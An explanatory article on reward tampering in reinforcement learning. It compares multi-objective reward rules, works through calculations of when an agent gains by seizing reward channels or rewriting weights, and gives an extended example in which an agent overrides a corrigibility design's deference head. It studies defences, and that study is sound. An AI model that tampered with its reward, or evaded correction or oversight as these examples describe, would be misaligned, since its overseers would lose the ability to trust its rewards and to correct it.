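# Do several reward signals, or evaluation by the current reward function, reduce an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward?

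## Reward signals, tampering and rewards with several parts

In reinforcement learning, a software agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it comes to prefer the actions that lead to the largest total reward. The designers have two jobs, which are to build an agent that is good at increasing the reward and to build a mechanism that gives high rewards only when the agent does what they want.

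A capable agent may find it easier to raise its reward by interfering with the mechanism that produces it than by doing the task. Researchers call this reward tampering. One proposal is to give the agent several separate reward signals, in the hope that it gains less by seizing any one of them. Another is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function does not in itself make a future score higher. Whether either proposal helps depends on which parts of the mechanism the agent can reach and how those parts fit together.

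### From the world to the number

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two quantities that are usually both called "reward". The *observed reward* is the number the agent receives, and the *intended reward* is the number the designers meant it to receive, which would follow the task exactly. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, draw a similar distinction between the reward that the designers implement, which depends only on observations, and the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world. In both papers, the agent optimises the observed or implemented reward rather than the intended reward that the designers care about.

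The designers of a cleaning robot, for example, might want clean floors and unbroken crockery. The path to the reward starts with the actual dirt and cups and ends with the agent. Sensors, such as a camera and a microphone, convert a small part of the world into data. A reward function, typically a program running on a nearby machine, converts the data into two values, one for cleanliness and one for breakage. Each value is a *reward channel*. An *aggregator* then turns the values into a choice, for instance by computing their weighted sum for each plan and preferring the plan with the highest sum. Many systems also have a loop back to people, because designers often train the reward function on human feedback and keep correcting it while the agent runs.

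Everything between the floor and the agent is measuring equipment in the same world as the robot. Textbook reinforcement learning leaves this equipment out. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after an action, and a reward for each state. The model assumes that a designer can attach rewards to states so that the highest total reward means a finished task. Everitt and colleagues relax this assumption by writing the reward as $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's parameters at that time. The parameters have a time index because the agent's actions may change them.

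### Tampering, gaming and wireheading

*Reward-function tampering* means changing the program or parameters that compute the reward, or the feedback that trains them. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and an agent maximising its score could use it to set the score directly. Some influence on a reward function is legitimate, since designers want the agent's behaviour to prompt corrections. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering as changing the function by violating a condition the designers rely on, such as that the agent leaves the source code and training feedback alone.

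*Input tampering* leaves the reward function intact but falsifies the information that goes into it. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Input tampering can be hard to distinguish from ordinary behavior. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera records, which is acceptable. A robot that holds a photograph in front of the lens also leaves the camera unaltered, but it breaks the link between the image and the features that matter for the task. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as pushing that link outside its intended range of variation.

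*Reward gaming* requires no interference. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) retell a well-known case in which an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot and repeatedly collect a stray reward instead of heading for the finishing line. The program and its inputs worked as built, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. DeepMind (2020) calls this "specification gaming" and attributes it to the task specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

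The categories overlap in input tampering, where the reward function computes correctly on false data and so rewards the agent by a measure that no longer matches the task. Everitt and colleagues therefore count input tampering as a special variety of gaming. The distinction still matters in practice. Africa and Ting point out that gaming calls for a better specification, whereas manipulation of the measurement calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot control its own reward. Adding a second reward channel for something the designers forgot improves the specification, but it takes a separate argument to show that this also helps against manipulation of the measurement.

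"Wireheading" is the older and looser word. It goes back to 1954 experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and the rats stimulated themselves compulsively. Its scope varies between authors. Everitt and colleagues apply it to an agent that alters the reward program or the program's output. Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process, which they treat as a subset of "reward hacking", or exploiting a flawed reward. Majha and colleagues use the broadest definition, listing six places where an agent that can modify itself might intervene: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the function that produces observations, the agent's belief about the world, and the rule that updates the belief. They conjecture that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' is either wireheading in this wide sense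 or specification gaming. Recent papers still differ in their usage. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) treats both wireheading and reward tampering as direct manipulation of the reward, while *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which is about wireheading, keeps the distinction between the reward function and its input when it reviews the field. That distinction matters more than the word, because a defence that protects one part of the reward process may leave the next part open to tampering.

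### Reading incentives off a diagram

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper is a causal question that can be partly answered with a graphical tool called a causal influence diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the tool with the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake. A decision node represents the recommendation, and a utility node represents the user's fitness, which the program maximises. Chance nodes represent everything else, here the user's actual physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker. Solid arrows mean that one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into the decision shows what information the program has when it decides, which here is the step count but not the actual activity.

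An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Both effects require arrows in the diagram, so the agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable $X$ only if a directed path, following the arrows forward, runs from its decision through $X$ to the reward. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that no model that fits the diagram contains an incentive to control $X$ if there is no such path, and that at least one does if there is.

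Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence the clicks, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and hence more predictable. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward, so the system has no reason to cause them on purpose. However, the model must predict the clicks of the original user. If it reflects the effects of earlier posts, the incentive to change opinions returns.

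Earlier definitions counted too much as an incentive. The 2019 method asked whether the agent would gain from setting a variable at will, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this includes events the agent cannot bring about. For example, the opinions users held before they opened the site affect their clicks, but no choice of posts can change those earlier opinions. The later definition is narrower and asks whether the agent's expected reward would differ if it could let its decision act on $X$ alone, with everything else left as it was.

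The method quickly identifies the undesired paths in tampering. The designers want the action to affect the reward through the state of the world. Reward-function tampering becomes possible when a second path runs from the action to the parameters $\Theta$ and on to the reward. In input tampering, the path runs from the action to the workings of the sensor, then to the observation and the reward. In Majha and colleagues' first model, the reward does not depend on the agent's observations, so the agent has no reason to falsify them. Adding one arrow, so that the reward is computed from the observations as it must be in any real system, gives the agent a reason to do so.

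A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. Its arrows show which variables may depend on which, without the numbers, and a variable with an arrow into the reward may make no difference to it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, where the path through its parameters remains but the agent has nothing to gain from using it. *Agent Incentives* also acknowledges that the method cannot compare the strength of incentives, which matters for rewards with several parts. A diagram could show that splitting a reward removed the incentive to tamper, but if splitting only halved the gain, the arrows would stay the same and only a calculation of payoffs would reveal the change.

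### Rocks and diamonds

The standard example of reward-function tampering is small enough for such a calculation. Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna place an agent on a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and the agent moves objects by pushing them. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to the goal area. Two further tiles hold the parameters of the reward function, one for each kind of object, and the reward at time $t$ is

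$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either −1 or +1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. The parameters are wrong at the start, so rocks earn reward and diamonds do not. Another tile represents the user, who corrects the parameters to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks when the agent visits it. The designers rely on the agent not walking around the user and staying off the parameter tiles.

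Suppose that the goal area holds one diamond and one rock at most. The formula then gives these rewards per time step:

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, delivers the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, delivers the rock | −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sets both parameters to +1, delivers both objects | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

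A standard agent, which maximises the total reward it will actually receive, takes the last course of action, setting both parameters to +1 and collecting rocks as well as diamonds. The middle row is also tampering, because the agent prevents a correction by avoiding the user, even though it changes neither parameter itself.

The detour takes time, so tampering earns more reward only if the episode lasts long enough. Suppose the honest route leaves $n$ steps that each earn a reward of 1, while the tampering route takes $k$ steps longer and earns nothing until both objects are in place. Tampering then earns $2(n-k)$ in total and the honest route earns $n$, so tampering earns more whenever $n$ exceeds $2k$.

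Africa and Ting prove a general version for the case where manipulation carries no penalty. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one action always produces an observed reward of 1, in every state, and honest work earns at most some $r < 1$ on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less, manipulating forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Working honestly for one step and acting optimally afterwards is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r$, which is positive because $r < 1$. These assumptions are demanding, since few agents can always get the maximum reward through manipulation without a penalty. A language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward can, and Africa and Ting go on to test that case.

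Everitt and colleagues built the gridworld to study changes to a reward function. They do not describe its reward as having several channels, but the formula combines two measurements, a count of diamonds and a count of rocks, using two weights that set how much each count matters and in which direction. The standard agent leaves both counts truthful and changes the weights. Having two parts gave no protection in this textbook case of tampering because the agent could change the rule that combined them. This shows that splitting a reward is not enough on its own, though one toy environment cannot show that splitting never helps.

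### Why anyone proposed more than one reward

A *vector-valued reward* is a list of channel values instead of a single number (a scalar). In the gridworld, the list would be the pair (diamonds, rocks). An agent cannot maximise a list directly, because one plan may be better on the first entry and worse on the second, so it needs a rule for comparing lists, called an aggregator. The most common aggregator is a weighted sum. Others take the minimum, so only the lowest value counts, or use a priority order, in which a channel counts only when all higher-priority channels tie.

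The proposal to use such rewards for advanced AI became prominent through a dispute about intelligence, not tampering. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that perception, language, learning and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise the reward an agent gets from its surroundings. They had a scalar reward in mind, and held that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. In one of their examples, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley write in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

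Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number is neither sufficient nor safe. Their mathematical argument concerns weighted sums. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two channels. For any weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided plans scores 5 or more and the balanced plan scores 4, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced plan. A minimum rule, which ranks plans by their lowest score, does select it. Some priority orders cannot be written as a scalar. Vamplew and colleagues add that animals handle hunger, thirst, the need for company and much else through separate systems, and that an agent which has learned about each channel separately can adapt almost immediately when people's priorities change.

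*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that having many drives does not by itself refute the scalar view, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number, and weights that shift with context can be included in the description of the state. A goal with a constraint, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a budget, is harder to reduce to a scalar. The best policy for such a goal may have to act at random some of the time, whereas any scalar objective has a best policy that involves no randomness.

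In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues argue that unrestricted maximisation of one simple reward is dangerous, and they compare the pebble collector with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. They also argue that designers will find it easier to state several objectives, including safety, than to combine everything into one number. They add that an agent with separate channels can explain its trade-offs and hand a decision back to people when it is unsure which trade-off they want. Most of this is argument from design experience. In the companion post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley cite evidence from their own work on side effects, where on some problems a single-objective agent took far longer to tune to a safe policy than a multi-objective one. They also suggest that several independently specified signals would further reduce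 the risk of a badly specified reward.

All of these claims concern gaming, where designers get the reward wrong, rather than an agent interfering with a reward that they got right. The 2021 reply mentions "reward hacking" once, next to misspecification. Neither the reply, the post, nor the short version that Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) published under the same title discusses tampering or wireheading. The closest passage in the reply admits that a superintelligent system might deceive its human overseers, but says that a multi-objective system would at least be more transparent.

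In the post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley make one proposal that bears on tampering, though they make it for other reasons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the objectives are combined before the reward reaches the agent. They would have the agent combine them itself, using the full list of rewards and a function that expresses what the user wants, which people can alter as laws and norms change. An adjustable rule for weighing the rewards is sensible in a system that must serve people for years, but it is also the part that the standard agent rewrites in the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

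## How splitting the reward changes what tampering pays

Suppose the agent can tamper with individual channels but not with the aggregator, the fixed function $f$ that combines them. The agent chooses the plan that $f$ scores highest. It *seizes* a channel when it makes the channel show its highest value regardless of what happens in the world. Whether seizing channels scores higher than honest work depends on the form of $f$, how well honest work scores, and which channels the agent can reach.

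### Several channels, one score

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* recommends research on agents that hold a separate value for each objective and combine the values when they compare actions. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that this may be ordinary reinforcement learning, since an agent that combines a list of values $V$ using a function $S$ has a single objective, $S(V)$. He still saw two advantages in keeping the list, which are that people can inspect $V$ and can change $S$ while the agent runs. Neither advantage reduces the reward the agent would get from taking control of a reward channel.

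An agent that maximises the expected value of $f$(observed channels) is still a scalar agent, because $f$ turns its several inputs into a single score. It gains from tampering whenever tampering raises that score. In an influence diagram, there is still a path from the action through a channel to the score.

Smith and his co-authors replied that it matters where the objectives are combined. In their technical work, the agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it selects an action. They would accept Byrnes's description for an agent whose objectives are already combined in the reward. A further reply noted that, in experiments, an agent that transforms each reward as it arrives learns more slowly than the other design and is more averse to risk, because it cannot first average a bad moment with better ones.

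A policy specifies how an agent acts in each situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single scalar reward on states and actions would rank all policies exactly as a given rule for combining several rewards does. They conclude that this happens only if the rule amounts to a linear weighting. Minimum rules, priority orders and thresholds have no such equivalent except in degenerate cases. Byrnes's description is therefore exact for weighted sums but holds only loosely for the other rules.

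The looser sense is enough to preserve the incentive to tamper. An agent that ranks policies by their lowest-valued channel still relies on the channels' future readings, so it scores a policy that falsifies a channel using the falsified value. Combining the channels later changes the order of the arithmetic but doesn't remove the falsified values.

### Averaging before or after combining

The order of the arithmetic can still change how much an agent gains. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the list of totals that the channels reach over one episode, which may vary by chance. There are two ways to score a policy:

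$$\text{expected scalarised return} = \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{R})], \qquad \text{scalarised expected return} = f(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]).$$

An agent with several reward channels can combine them within each episode and then average the results, or average each channel over many episodes and then combine the averages. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend combining first for a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about the outcome of that one treatment, and averaging first for a delivery company that cares about its average fuel use and delivery time.

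In their example, the score is twice the first channel minus the product of the other two. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal chance. Both outcomes score 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), scores only 5. A second action always yields (8, −3, −3), which scores 7. The first action is therefore better if outcomes are scored before averaging, and the second is better if they are averaged before scoring. When they trained a simple learning agent on this choice, it stored only the average of each channel. In all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less, it settled on the second action, which is wrong for anyone who cares about single episodes.

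If nothing varies by chance, the two criteria agree. Seizing every channel removes the variation, so it earns the same score under both, but honest work may not. In an invented example, the score is the lower of two channels, a seized channel always reads 1, and each seizure carries a penalty of 0.10. Honest work yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, which scores 0 if the agent combines the channels before averaging and 0.5 if it averages first. Seizing both channels is worthwhile under both criteria, but it gains 0.80 if the agent combines first and only 0.30 if it averages first. Seizing one channel gains 0.40 if the agent combines first and loses 0.10 if it averages first. The choice of criterion therefore affects the size of the incentive and sometimes which channels are worth seizing. An agent that dislikes uneven outcomes within an episode can have more to gain from tampering,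 because tampering makes the outcome certain.

### Seizing every channel

A more general argument, which follows from the definitions rather than from the papers cited here, covers almost every rule. Suppose each channel ranges from 0 to 1, and one policy tampers with every channel so that it shows 1 at every step. No honest policy can do better on any channel. A rule is strictly monotone if raising one channel without lowering another always improves a policy's ranking. Under such a rule, the tampering policy ranks above every honest policy that gets less than 1 on at least one channel at some step.

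Priority orders and weighted sums with positive weights are strictly monotone, but the minimum is not, because raising a channel other than the lowest leaves the score unchanged. Under the minimum, full seizure still scores higher than honest work that leaves any channel below 1. The argument also holds under both ways of averaging, because the tampering policy produces the same channel values in every outcome.

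Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a related result for a single scalar reward. He gives the agent an action called REWIRE, which permanently replaces its reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. An agent that maximises its discounted total reward takes this action whenever it can. Nayebi's remedy replaces the single reward with several separate ones. But if REWIRE could set all of them to their maximum, the agent would have the same reason to take it. Something else has to stop it, such as a penalty for tampering, a reward signal it cannot tamper with, or a rule under which a higher reading is not always better.

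### The mean and the minimum compared

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect a penalty for tampering can have. There are three reward channels. Seizing a channel sets it to 1 and subtracts 0.10 from the final score, while the other channels keep their honest values.

Suppose there are three channels and honest work scores 0.6 on each, so the mean and the minimum are both 0.6. Seizing a channel raises its score to 1 but subtracts 0.10 from the agent's total. If the reward is the mean, seizing one channel raises it to 0.733, a net gain of 0.033. The second and third seizures each add the same amount, so seizing all three gains 0.10. If the reward is the minimum, seizing one channel leaves it at 0.6, for a net loss of 0.10, and seizing two loses 0.20. The minimum rises to 1 only when the agent seizes all three, which gives a net gain of 0.10.

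Taking the minimum of the three channels looks safer here than taking their mean because an agent that can tamper with only one or two has no reason to do so, but an agent that can tamper with all three gains exactly as much as it would under the mean.

The comparison reverses if honest work produces unequal values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is again 0.6. Seizing the two lower channels raises it to 0.967, for a net gain of 0.17, the largest available. The minimum starts at 0.3. Seizing the lowest channel raises it to 0.6, for a net gain of 0.20, and seizing the middle one as well raises it to 0.9, for a net gain of 0.40. Seizing all three raises the minimum to 1.0 but leaves the net gain at 0.40. The largest net gain from tampering is therefore more than twice as high under the minimum as under the mean, because the minimum depends only on the lowest channel.

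When the reward is a weighted sum of the channels, seizing channel $i$ benefits the agent if $w_i(1-h_i)$ exceeds what the agent loses by seizing it, where $w_i$ is the channel's weight and $h_i$ its honest value. The other channels don't affect this condition. When the reward is the minimum of the channels, tampering benefits the agent only if it seizes every channel tied for the lowest value. The gain, before subtracting what the agent loses by tampering, is the increase in the lowest value across all channels.

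Adding channels does make seizing all of them less worthwhile if the agent must break into each one separately. With an honest value of 0.6 throughout and a deduction of 0.10 per channel seized, seizing every channel for a single decision leaves the agent worse off once there are more than four. But a break-in usually needs to happen only once, while the reward keeps coming. If the agent takes the deduction for $k$ channels once and then collects for $n$ steps, seizing them all yields a net gain when $0.4n > 0.1k$. With a hundred channels, that requires more than 25 steps. And if one program computes all hundred, a single break-in may be enough to seize them all.

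### Securing one channel

A *secured channel* is one whose value the agent can raise only by bringing about what the channel measures. If the final score is the minimum of the channels, it can't exceed the true value of a secured channel, whatever the agent does to the others. When all three channels have an honest value of 0.6, securing any one of them removes the gain from tampering under the minimum, but under the mean the agent can still gain 0.067 by seizing the other two.

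When the honest values differ, it matters which channel the designers secure:

| Secured channel (honest values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | Best net gain under the mean | Best net gain under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| The channel at 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| The channel at 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| The channel at 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 |

In this example, securing the best-performing channel does not reduce the incentive to tamper, because the agent had no need to seize that channel. Securing the worst-performing one removes the incentive if the reward is the minimum of the channels, and leaves a little of it if the reward is the mean. The protection comes from having a secured channel and a rule that lets that channel cap the score. Using several channels or taking the minimum is not enough by itself.

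Skalse and Abate show that the minimum rule reduces to a single scalar reward only when one channel is lowest under every policy. If that channel is the secured one, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the others, but the others also don't guide its behavior, so designers could have used the secured channel alone. If another channel is sometimes lowest, it does guide the agent, which then has a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest, and that may be tampering if the channel is unsecured.

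The table also assumes that honest values stay the same when the agent tampers. This makes the minimum look more resistant to tampering than it is, because agents can usually shift their effort. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose, with numbers invented here, that the robot has 1.8 units of effort and one unit cleans one room completely. Under the minimum, its best honest strategy is to bring each room to 0.6. If the attic channel is secured, the robot can still seize the kitchen channel, which deducts 0.10 from its score. It can then leave the kitchen uncleaned and divide its effort between the attic and the bedroom, bringing each to 0.9. Its score after the deduction is 0.8 instead of 0.6.

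The secured channel worked in this case, since the attic really is cleaner. It caps the robot's score at what honest work on the attic can earn, which can be much higher than what the robot would earn while looking after the whole house. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a related problem that arises without tampering. A robot rewarded only for the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although a person who values the rooms equally would rank the bedroom and kitchen higher. A secured channel that covers only part of the task leaves this problem unsolved for the rest.

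### Thresholds and priorities

A threshold rule gives a channel no further credit once its value reaches a set level. One version, defined by Skalse and Abate, ranks policies by how many channels reach their thresholds. If each threshold is 0.5, honest values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 already give a perfect result, and seizing a channel would only leave the agent worse off. With honest values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the agent has a reason to seize only the third channel. Thresholds that the agent can reach honestly can therefore remove an incentive to tamper that remains when the reward is the mean or the minimum of the channels. The rule is weak just below a threshold, where an agent at 0.49 gains as much from a tiny falsification as an agent at zero gains from a large one. Securing a channel ensures that its threshold can only be met honestly, but the agent can still meet the other thresholds by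 seizing their channels.

In another version, the agent maximises one channel while keeping a second above a threshold, for example producing as much as possible while safety stays above 0.8. An agent that can seize the safety channel can fake the safety reading and then pursue production without limit. If the safety channel is secured, the agent must actually keep safety above 0.8. It may still seize the production channel, because the constraint deters this only if it pushes the safety reading below 0.8.

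The same condition determines whether a priority order deters tampering. Suppose that the agent can seize the first channel in the order and that honest work leaves that channel at 0.9. Raising it to 1 takes precedence over everything lower in the order, so if seizing the channel reduces reward only in lower channels, no loss is large enough to deter the agent. In the worked example, this gain from 0.9 to 1 mattered least.

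Securing the first channel reverses this. If tampering anywhere lowers the reward from that channel even slightly, no gain in a lower-ranked channel can make up for the loss. If tampering leaves that reward unchanged, the choice depends on the second channel, which the agent is free to seize. The first channel must therefore be secure and also detect tampering with the others. Skalse, Howe and colleagues make a similar point about rewards in general, observing that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering if the effects of tampering appeared in the state it reads. A commenter on the essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert likewise argued that incentives for self-modification become much easier to manage when designers can add reward terms that read physical sensors. Those terms are also channels, and the argument holds only while the sensors report correctly.

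### A priority-ordered design

Nayebi's proposal is a useful test because it gives explicit formulas. His aim is a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown. In the basic version, the agent has one move. It may act, wait for a person to approve the action, or switch itself off. Five separate rewards, which he calls heads, score the result:

1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
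2. Switch access is 0 if the off-switch remains as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 if anything is false.
4. Low impact is 0 if the agent's move leaves a set of other goals as attainable as before, and negative otherwise.
5. Task usefulness lies between $-B$ and $B$.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, which is another word for priority-ordered, but the formula is a weighted sum,

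$$U_A = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i,$$

with weights that decrease down the list and have minimum gaps between them. With $B = 1$ and a smallest non-zero impact penalty of 0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy his conditions. Acting without approval then costs 20 points on the deference head. Truthfulness, low impact and the task together can vary by at most 19, so nothing they offer in that move repays the loss. Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in this one-move game waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and pursues the task within those limits.

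The design reduces the incentive to tamper. Honest behaviour already gets the maximum reward from the first four heads, so the agent gains nothing by seizing those alone. It could gain by seizing the task head, but if that requires an unapproved action, it would lose 20 points to gain at most 2.

That calculation changes if the action also rewrites the deference head and the agent has a future. The following case extends Nayebi's example and is not in his paper. Suppose honest work scores 0.2 on the task, for a total of 16.2 per step. An unapproved action loses 20 points once, but from the next step on it holds all five heads at their maximum, for a total of 17. The agent then gains an extra 0.8 per step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, those gains are worth $0.8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 20 once $\gamma$ is above about 0.96. An agent that follows a true priority order would never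 make this trade, but one that maximizes a weighted sum will if it cares enough about later rewards, because many small gains can add up to more than any finite gap.

Nayebi's theorem for games with many moves reflects this difficulty, because it requires each safety margin to exceed a bound on what later rewards could contribute. He notes that when $\gamma$ is 1/2 or more, a larger weight on deference cannot satisfy the requirement, and he suggests clipping the rewards to tighten the bound. His stated conditions appear to be stricter still. The bound is $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. This sum is greater than $4\alpha_4$, while the margin for low impact is less than $\alpha_4$. The margin can therefore exceed the bound only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, which means that $\gamma$ must be below 1/9 and the agent must value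 a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. These conditions are sufficient for safety in the worst case, so the proof does not cover an agent that fails them, though such an agent need not misbehave.

The heads also have to be secure for the theorems to apply. Nayebi allows for errors in learned heads, and bounds the probability of a failure by a multiple of the largest error over all possible histories. A seized deference head that shows +1 when the truth is −1 creates an error of 20 points, which raises the bound far above 1, where it guarantees nothing. By assuming a small error everywhere, the theorem assumes that nobody has seized a head. Nayebi says that in practice he would hard-wire the five heads, and he acknowledges that adversaries could overwrite them in an open-ended world. His proofs show how to give secured safety heads enough weight to overrule the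 task, but leave open how to secure them.

### Soft minimums and stable targets

Other designs soften the minimum. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) starts from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Its rule gives diminishing credit for larger gains on a channel and penalties that grow exponentially with losses, so the agent looks after its weakest channel without ignoring the others. A later journal article, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2023), develops the idea further.

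According to the essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, an agent of this kind solved a toy problem about breakable bottles faster than an agent that had to meet a safety threshold before working on performance. It also scored better on the safety objective in some circumstances. The experiment gave the agent no way to falsify a reward channel, so the result is evidence only about balancing objectives whose channels are accurate.

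The worked example can give an idea of what would happen if it had. A simple soft minimum, chosen for ease of calculation and different from the formula that Smith and colleagues use, is

$$g(x) = -\frac{1}{a}\ln\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-a x_i}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of channels. It approaches the mean when $a$ is close to zero and the minimum when $a$ is large. Take $a = 5$ and the honest values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The best seizure, of the two lower channels, nets 0.29, which lies between 0.17 for the mean and 0.40 for the minimum. With three honest values of 0.6, seizing one or two channels does not pay, and seizing all three nets 0.10.

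A secured channel limits the score less tightly under this rule. If the channel's true value is $s$, the score can reach at most $s + (\ln k)/a$, which is 0.52 for a secured channel at 0.3. In the example, that limit is low enough to deter tampering, because the agent would lose more than it gained by seizing either or both of the other two channels. If seizing them lost the agent little enough, it would gain overall by tampering. The softer rule gives the unsecured channels more influence over ordinary decisions, which also gives the agent more to gain by seizing them.

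A homeostatic reward channel has a target, as body temperature does, and readings above the target are as bad as readings below it. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (January 2025), Roland Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals make AI systems safer and better aligned, an idea he had written about since 2017. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposes AI safety benchmarks with several objectives and several agents, based on biological and economic themes.

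When a reading has a target value, the agent has no reason to push it as high as possible. An agent that wants a reading of exactly 0.6 gains nothing by making it 1. The argument about seizing every channel still applies in a modified form, because a policy that fixes every reading at its target gets the best possible score. But tampering doesn't improve the score if honest work already holds the readings at their targets.

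Real readings drift, however, so an agent can still gain by freezing the reading at its target. Suppose that the penalty is the squared distance from the target and that honest work leaves the reading 0.1 too high or too low at each step. The penalty is then 0.01 per step. If freezing the reading lowers the agent's score by 0.10 once, the agent makes up that loss after ten steps and gains from then on. In the earlier example with three honest values of 0.6, seizing all the channels raised the score by 0.40 per step, before subtracting any loss from the tampering itself, so the target has cut the gain by a factor of forty. That may be enough to remove the incentive to tamper if the agent's task is short or tampering lowers its score by much more. If the agent runs indefinitely, the small gains eventually add up to more than the one-time loss.

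Securing one homeostatic channel has the same effect as under the rules above. If the agent adds up the penalties, it can freeze the other readings but must correct the secured one by acting on the world. If only the largest deviation counts, the secured reading limits how good the score can be. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list combining bounded and unbounded objectives in the same agent as an open question. Under a sum, a single unbounded channel would restore the original problem, because the agent could always gain by pushing that reading higher, however well it kept the bounded ones on target.

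## Judging futures by the current reward function

A channel secured by isolation or encryption keeps the agent out of part of the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences will hold indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most of them. Their alternative leaves the reward function within the agent's reach but removes what the agent would gain by changing it. Under *current-reward-function evaluation*, the agent still predicts what would happen if it rewrote the function, but it scores that future with its current function.

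### The change of objective

Suppose the agent has to act at time $k$ and the episode ends at time $m$. A standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Here the parameters in force at time $t$ score the state at time $t$. An agent that can change the parameters can therefore raise the sum by improving the states or by improving the scores that the states receive. The new objective is

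$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

To judge futures by the current reward function, the agent reads that function's present parameters $\Theta_k$, simulates the states that each plan would lead to, and scores them all using $\Theta_k$. It then takes the first action of the best plan. At time $k+1$ it repeats the process with whatever parameters it finds then. No action at time $k$ can alter $\Theta_k$, because its value is already set when the agent acts.

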